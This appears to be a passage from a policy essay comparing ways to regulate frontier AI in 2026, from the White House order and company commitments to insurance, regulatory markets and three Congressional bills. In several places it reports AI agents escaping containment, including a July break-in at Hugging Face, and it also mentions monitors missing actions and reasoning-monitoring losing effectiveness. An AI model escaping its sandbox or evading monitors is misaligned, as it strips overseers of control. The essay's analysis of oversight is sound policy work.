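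Amodei gives no figures for how often competition for staff has worked, and he runs the company that the story makes look good. The same essay also calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development, which suggests he doesn't think competition for staff is enough.

Anthropic's record also shows that outsiders can rely less on a framework when it becomes more flexible. The company narrowed its promise to pause in February. It was still free to delay training as a precaution, and did so in November, but nobody outside the company could have counted on that delay.

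### The federal order that became an approval system

The federal government also began with a voluntary arrangement. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered, and officials would then have access to each one for 30 days. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

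Some critics doubted that the White House AI order would stay voluntary. On the day Trump signed it, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised its rejection of licensing but warned that classified tests and federal decisions could still turn into gatekeeping (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

Within two weeks the administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the more powerful Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced both models out of public access. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

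Dean Ball had predicted this. On 26 June he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created an approval system in all but name, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are". He meant that even the administration did not know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

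If he is right, officials decided that a model was too dangerous without knowing what would make it safe enough. That can be defensible for a few weeks, because a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could do irreversible harm. Guerreiro and colleagues' analysis also supports a limited release while officials study the results. But a company can't work towards a standard that nobody has stated, and other developers learn nothing from the decision.

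Unstated criteria also make it easier to punish a company for other reasons. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priorities had shifted towards "taking down Anthropic". He is from a libertarian institute, but supporters of regulation disliked the arrangement too. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

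*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Some secrecy is useful, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test questions classified while publishing the rule for which models need testing. Officials could do the same with the pass mark.

### Deadlines for standards nobody has written

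On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. They promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

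The companies agreed dates in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
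| January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | A meeting of a board committee to review compliance, as an aim only |

A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has finished the standards the auditor will check, and the audit itself has no deadline. The European Union also set deadlines before it had standards, and had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI when the committees writing the standards were late. The American companies are less likely to miss their deadline, because each writes its own standards and can choose ones it already meets.

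Early dates oblige six rivals to start at the same time, so none falls behind by going first, and an auditor who arrives early could help to expose vague drafting. But good auditors may not be available. ARI says an independent market for this work does not yet exist, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

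The commitments would be more informative if companies published their standards. Under the knowledge argument, six companies choosing six different sets of controls is useful variety, but outsiders can compare the results only if they know what each company chose and what went wrong.

### Judging companies by what they report

When KQED wrote about the July break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment. The others may have had no escapes, may not have noticed them, or may have chosen not to disclose them. Suppose one company has ten escapes, notices nine and reports them all, while another has ten, notices two and reports one. Judged by public reports, the first company would look nine times as dangerous, even though it was more careful.

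SB 53 only partly corrects this. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the Legislature exempted these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, so officials may learn something that outside researchers can't check.

The steps companies took in 2026 are also poor evidence of what they would do if governments left them alone. OpenAI's August pause came while state officials were examining the break-in, and by the time Anthropic announced its delay, California had sued OpenAI and Newsom had proposed a stronger law. Some of this caution may have been an attempt to avoid regulation. With so few companies and less than a year of experience, nobody can tell how much came from that motive and how much from a sincere search for better measures.

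Knowledge inside a company does not always reach the people who decide. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the staff closest to the danger knew about it, as Hayek would have expected, but lacked the authority to act on it. Boeing had the same problem with the 737 MAX.

Outside investigators from METR produced the fullest account of the break-in. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that they examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. The investigators were not sure how far to trust the models' summaries. They also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity. OpenAI raised their limit tenfold, but a company that wanted to keep its failures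 private could have refused.

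## Proposals for regulation that can change as knowledge grows

California lets each company choose its own safety measures but gives nobody the power to reject a poor choice. Several proposals would give that power to a regulator, a private verifier or an insurer while keeping the measures easy to change. The government would still need some knowledge under every proposal, though it would seldom need to know which measure is best.

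### Principles that become rules

Schuett and colleagues propose that the legislature first require developers to follow broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and add specific rules only where good practice is already clear. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how each developer complies. Meanwhile, the government would urgently hire people who understand the technology. As practice matures, the regulator would turn more of the principles into rules.

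Suppose eight developers must take reasonable care to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and they try five different combinations of safeguards. Outside testers attack all eight models. Two of the combinations withstand the attacks for a day, and the rest fail within an hour. The regulator can then tell the companies with weaker safeguards that they are not taking reasonable care, without having to work out the ideal safeguard itself. If the same two combinations continue to perform better over several generations of models, the regulator can make a rule that safeguards must withstand a day of attacks. AISI's finding that protection varies across companies suggests that such comparisons would be informative.

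Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. They assume that nobody understands the risks well and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have interests that differ from the public's. In their view, regulators lack expertise and information, yet can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertain law. Schuett and colleagues say that someone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably prefer a more rule-heavy approach.

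The assumption about judging is the most doubtful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, the central question was whether a model could work independently for long periods, and OpenAI had no definitive test for that. A regulator enforcing a duty of care would have needed such a test too.

No government has tried this sequence on frontier AI, but Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles in the mid-2000s. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered the first run on a British bank for more than a century. The authority's own review found that it had supervised the bank badly. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Yet detailed rules did no better at Northern Rock, which raised its dividend weeks before the run because new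 international formulas for bank capital implied that it had more than it needed. Supervisors could have acted under either kind of rule if they had looked hard at how the bank funded itself. This is why Schuett and colleagues pair their principles with close oversight.

A regulator might also turn a practice into a rule just as the practice stops working. For example, monitoring AI models' written reasoning seemed to be maturing as a practice in 2025 but was becoming less effective by the end of 2026. The regulator could give each new rule an expiry date and keep the general duty of care in force alongside it, so that no company could defend itself by pointing to an obsolete safeguard.

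### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of one of them.
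4. The private regulators set detailed requirements, check that clients meet them, and compete by finding better or cheaper methods.
5. The government checks the private regulators' results and takes away the licences of those that fall short.

Recent bills call these private bodies independent verification organisations. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual reasoning that verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition encourages them to keep their standards current. Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

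Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot lasting several years, in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. The pilot is too new to have produced results. California's Senate Bill 813, which offered certified developers stronger legal protection, failed in 2026. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

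The government has to be able to tell whether a model is safe, even if it doesn't know how to make one safe. Clark and Hadfield's earlier version of the proposal, from 2019, used the example of attackers who trick the AI in commercial drones. Officials can count drone crashes, but for engineered epidemics they would have to give the verifiers a substitute measure, such as how long a model resists attacks by experts. If the government can only say that the risk must be acceptably low, the verifiers will decide what is acceptable.

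The government must also catch verifiers that do poor work. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this problem using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies do best. They compared two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A "bounty" pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

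Bounties for catching violations can stop working once they deter companies from committing them. Suppose thorough testing costs a verifier 20 and the bounty is 100. Companies soon learn which verifiers are thorough and behave well in front of them, so a thorough verifier catches nobody and loses 20, while a lazy one catches nobody and loses nothing. Before long all the verifiers are lazy, and companies can cut corners.

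Now suppose the government pays every verifier 100 unless it discovers a miss. A thorough verifier earns 80. A lazy verifier's clients cut corners, and if the government discovers half of those lapses, the lazy verifier earns 50 on average, less than the thorough one. But if the government discovers only one lapse in ten, the lazy verifier earns 90 and the market fails again. With these invented numbers, officials have to discover more than a fifth of the lapses, so they need some testers of their own, even though the system was designed to spare them the testing.

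AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The other group kept hiring its own auditors.

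Under the usual system, auditors repeatedly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The reform revealed existing knowledge that the old system had hidden, but added nothing new about how to control pollution.

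European rules on medical devices have the same weakness. Manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier from an approved list. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

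An AI law could copy the Gujarat reforms by having the government assign verifiers to companies. This would lose part of the original idea, because companies could no longer reward better verifiers by hiring them. The government could reward them instead, by giving more work to verifiers whose findings are confirmed when others repeat the tests.

Verifiers depend more on their clients when there are few developers. If five verifiers share five frontier companies, each has one client on average and might go out of business without it. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors could be in this position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent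 than a private industry built from scratch. Regulatory markets make more sense for the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing a law's coverage on a company's spending. The law's duties could then apply to the whole company, including how it guards its secrets and what it does with models it never releases. This suits dangers that arise before release, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The first version of the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, adopted part of the idea. It tied coverage to "substantial" investment in AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

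A government can find out what a company spends far more easily than what a model can do. Judging whether the company is careful is harder than checking its spending. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration started a pilot with nine medical software companies, including Apple and Fitbit, to test whether it could assess how a company works and then review its products more lightly. When the pilot ended in 2022, the agency concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme. Too few products had gone through the pilot to show whether good companies reliably make safe software.

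Bank supervision has a longer record. Examiners get to know a large bank over years and can see its internal papers. Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review found that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. So examiners inside an AI company could gather the knowledge that Hayek thought officials would lack, but their findings might change nothing unless the law said what must happen after a warning.

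A legislature could add a separate trigger, such as a failed capability test, to cover a dangerous company that spends less than the threshold, but it would then need such a test.

### Compulsory insurance

Under a compulsory insurance scheme, the law makes developers liable for certain harms and requires them to have insurance up to a set amount before they release a model. The insurer inspects the developer, sets conditions and charges a lower premium if the developer takes precautions that the insurer can verify. Insurers revise their premiums after each claim or near miss. AI Frontiers prefers this to hired verifiers because an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money.

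Insurance addresses the main defect Shavell found in liability, which is that companies cannot lose more than they own. An uninsured developer with $1 billion in assets has no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. If it were fully insured, its premium for that risk would be at least $100 million, so removing the risk would save it money.

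The government would have to decide which harms count, how much insurance to require and whether the insurers could pay, but it could leave the choice of precautions to others. Insurers would then have to estimate the chance of harms that have never happened, which some do not want to do. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

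Insurers have improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it covered. But boilers burst often enough for an insurer to learn why. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers usually do much less to reduce their customers' risks than legal scholars suppose. An insurer that pays for research into safer methods can't easily stop its rivals from using the results.

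American nuclear power is a closer precedent for rare disasters. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry created an institute that inspects its members' plants, and a good rating can lower a plant's premiums. AI companies in a similar pool would have reason to inspect one another, and they would have the technical knowledge to interpret their findings, which most insurers lack.

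Even that pool is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, around ten times the American limit. No insurer could cover a large epidemic. Compulsory insurance would therefore work best for serious but bounded harms, such as an AI agent damaging other companies' computers. Someone else would still need the power to stop the release of a model that threatened greater harm.

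### Continuous safety management

Certification usually happens once, before a product goes on sale. AI models change too often for that to work well. If a review takes 30 days and a developer updates its model every six weeks, the newest version will be under review for 30 days out of every 42. And if the developer gives an approved model new tools, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, the certificate no longer matches the system people are using.

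Aviation supplements certification with safety management systems. An airline collects reports and flight data, looks for hazards, estimates how serious each is, makes a change, then checks the data again to see whether it worked. The Federal Aviation Administration has required large American airlines to do this since 2018 and extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. For an AI developer, the data might include successful jailbreaks, actions a monitor missed and reports from staff who distrust a test result.

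The US Food and Drug Administration can approve updates to AI-based medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan listing the updates it expects to make, the tests it will run on each and the results each must achieve. Once the agency approves the plan, the company can make those updates without asking again, but anything outside the plan needs a new review. The agency doesn't have to predict which update will be best, but it must be able to tell whether the proposed tests would catch a bad one. That is realistic for software that looks for tumours in scans, but a frontier developer would have trouble listing what its next model will be able to do.

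A company can also document the whole cycle without carrying it out in practice. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a safety management system before a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in flight in January 2024. The following month, experts appointed by the aviation agency found that Boeing's procedures followed the official framework, but that many employees did not understand their part in them. Senior managers and other staff also had different views of the company's safety culture. Inspectors can reduce this problem by questioning staff as well as reading the manual, as those experts did.

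Continuous management has no built-in point at which someone would tell a company to stop. A regulator would have to create one by deciding in advance which readings require a company to stop, such as a set number of undetected escapes from a sandbox in one month. Choosing that number is the same problem as choosing the failure rate in a performance-based rule.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Before a trial in a regulatory sandbox, the company and the regulator agree which rules to relax, how many customers may take part, how long the trial will last and what will end it early. Afterwards the regulator can let the company carry on, stop it or change the rules for everyone.

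Britain's financial regulator opened its sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020), in a study for the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it, compared with companies that had not entered. That may mean investors trusted the regulator's selection. Like the studies Allen reviewed, the study does not show whether anyone else benefited.

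The sandboxes in the EU's AI Act give companies only limited protection. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines, but it still has to pay for any damage it does to others. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, and used the experience to write practical guides for other companies. Nobody has yet measured whether companies that use the guides build safer systems.

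Officials running a sandbox must know which rules they can relax without exposing people to serious harm. They probably know this for a loan-approval tool, because a mistake affects one applicant and the lender can correct it. A model that might help with a biological weapon is a poor candidate because a single failure during the trial could be disastrous. A government could still run a supervised trial of such a model, but under stricter rules, with selected users and extra monitoring. Another problem is that developers volunteer for sandboxes, and those that most need supervision are the least likely to apply.

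### The case for standards set by government

Many people who want AI regulation think these designs leave too much to companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state laws. Two days later, twenty organisations and five individuals sent senators a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo.

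The letter asks Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. It also asks for compulsory independent evaluations, both before a company uses a model internally and before release, and for states to keep the right to go further. The signatories mainly argue that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep even their own promises, because companies have released products that endangered users and have not been fully open about models that escaped control.

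Another argument for government standards holds despite the knowledge problem. How much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, so a developer's engineers have no special authority to answer it. A developer may know better than any official whether the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million, but the people who would suffer the disaster, or their representatives, should decide whether one in a thousand is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark accept this, so in their proposal the government sets the required outcome.

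The letter specifies who should decide what to require, but it does not name any technical measures. It is consistent with both a rule requiring a particular filter and a regulatory market, so critics who think it asks a committee to pick remedies in advance are misreading it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would settle much more of the content of regulation in advance. Under its proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

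The models for this scale are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Both work because people can tell which category or level a hazard belongs in. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which staff can measure, and the biosafety levels rest on decades of experience with infections in laboratories. AI has no comparable quantity to measure, as the trouble with compute thresholds illustrates. Six months is also a short time to develop such a scale. European standards committees had almost two years to define terms such as accuracy and robustness, and they missed their deadline.

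A rough scale could still be useful. The agencies could start with the best-understood safeguards, such as basic security for model weights, publish those quickly, and mark the harder entries as provisional. The framework's comparison with nuclear safety also supports the modest claim that courts and inspectors can do their jobs more easily when all developers use the same levels.

### What Amodei asks Congress to do

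Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies these standards would bind, has also asked for compulsory standards. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei conceded part of the knowledge argument. Amodei wrote that it was hard to design the right policies, even for those who wanted to, when AI's large effects had not yet arrived and nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic had therefore supported measures that kept options open or produced information, such as transparency laws.

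By June, Amodei thought this was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposed compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying government should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high standards.

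In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of frontier development. He called this an early outline. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want to act, though the White House may resist.

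Three of these principles mainly produce information, so they require little foresight from government. The other two require more. To limit the speed of AI progress, officials need a way to measure it, and one candidate, pretraining loss, has the faults that Kaplan described. They also need to choose a speed, and nobody knows how to do that from evidence. A government might defend a cautious limit by arguing that it gives people time to study each model, without claiming that the number is right.

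Amodei also has a stake in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay in the series, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. Limiting the whole industry's pace may suit whichever company is ahead. This is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details. It doesn't weaken the case for testing and auditing, which organisations with no AI products to sell also want.

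### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a 269-page discussion draft became a bill containing the draft's core provisions on frontier AI in seven weeks. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version gave developers duties that grew with their size, including risk-management plans, audits and incident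 reports, under uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version drops that uniformity and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

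Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act, which she proposed with fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, as "built to adapt as the technology changes". They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

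| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Models must meet standards set by government |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
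| What officials would work out later | How to evaluate models | How to evaluate models | The standards, and any limits on the growth of capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, though it specifies few technical details. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. The bill does not set a rate of growth, so a critic of advance rules would have to object to CAISI's later decisions. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, even if CAISI did not foresee those actions.

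Leaving the content of the rules to an agency helps only if the agency can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that a requirement to pass a test before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An overloaded agency would have to choose between delaying harmless models and letting dangerous ones through.

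An approval system also needs to state its criteria for approval. Developers could see no such criteria in the June export controls on Claude Fable 5. The MONITOR Act would improve on this if the regulator published the results a model must achieve. Otherwise, developers would face the same uncertainty under a system with a firmer legal basis.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when the act became law would take about 7 × 10²⁴ when those provisions took effect. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. CAISI needs time to write standards before it can test models against them, but some duties could start sooner. Companies could report incidents and training compute, and give evaluators access, within weeks of the act becoming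 law. What the evaluators learned would then help CAISI write the standards.

The emergency power would cover the gap, but only if somebody notices the danger in time. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had the power to ground the plane and an estimate of the risk, but did not ground it. An emergency order is more likely to come in time if the law names findings, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, that require the Secretary of Commerce to decide by a set deadline whether to issue one.

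All three texts are likely to change. Any bill that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The designs side by side

The entries for the three bills follow Hashim and colleagues' descriptions. Several of the other proposals depend on powers that a legislature would have to grant.

| Design | Who picks the safety measure | When | How mistakes come to light | Who can stop a dangerous release meanwhile |
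|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that become rules | The company at first, the regulator more and more | As the company works, then whenever the regulator writes a rule | Regulators and outside testers compare companies | The regulator, if the law lets it order a halt |
| Regulatory market | The private verifier and its client | Continually, as verifiers improve their methods | The government rechecks the verifiers' work | The verifier, if the company needs its certificate |
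| Company-based regulation | The company | As it works | Examiners see internal records | The regulator, if the law says what follows a warning |
| Compulsory insurance | The company, under the insurer's conditions | Before cover starts and at each renewal | Inspections, near misses and claims | The insurer, if the company cannot release without cover |
| Continuous safety management | The company | Whenever its data reveal a hazard | Operating data and inspections | The company, or a regulator that set stopping points in advance |
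| Regulatory sandbox | The company and the regulator together | Before and during the trial | Results of the trial | The regulator, but only inside the trial |
| Published hazard levels | Government agencies | Within six months, then at each revision | Tests against real incidents | Whoever has the power to enforce the levels |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mostly the company | As it develops its models | Independent verifiers | The federal government |
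| MONITOR Act | Mostly the company, subject to approval | Before each release | Independent verifiers | The new regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The company, within government standards | Mostly from 18 months after enactment | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
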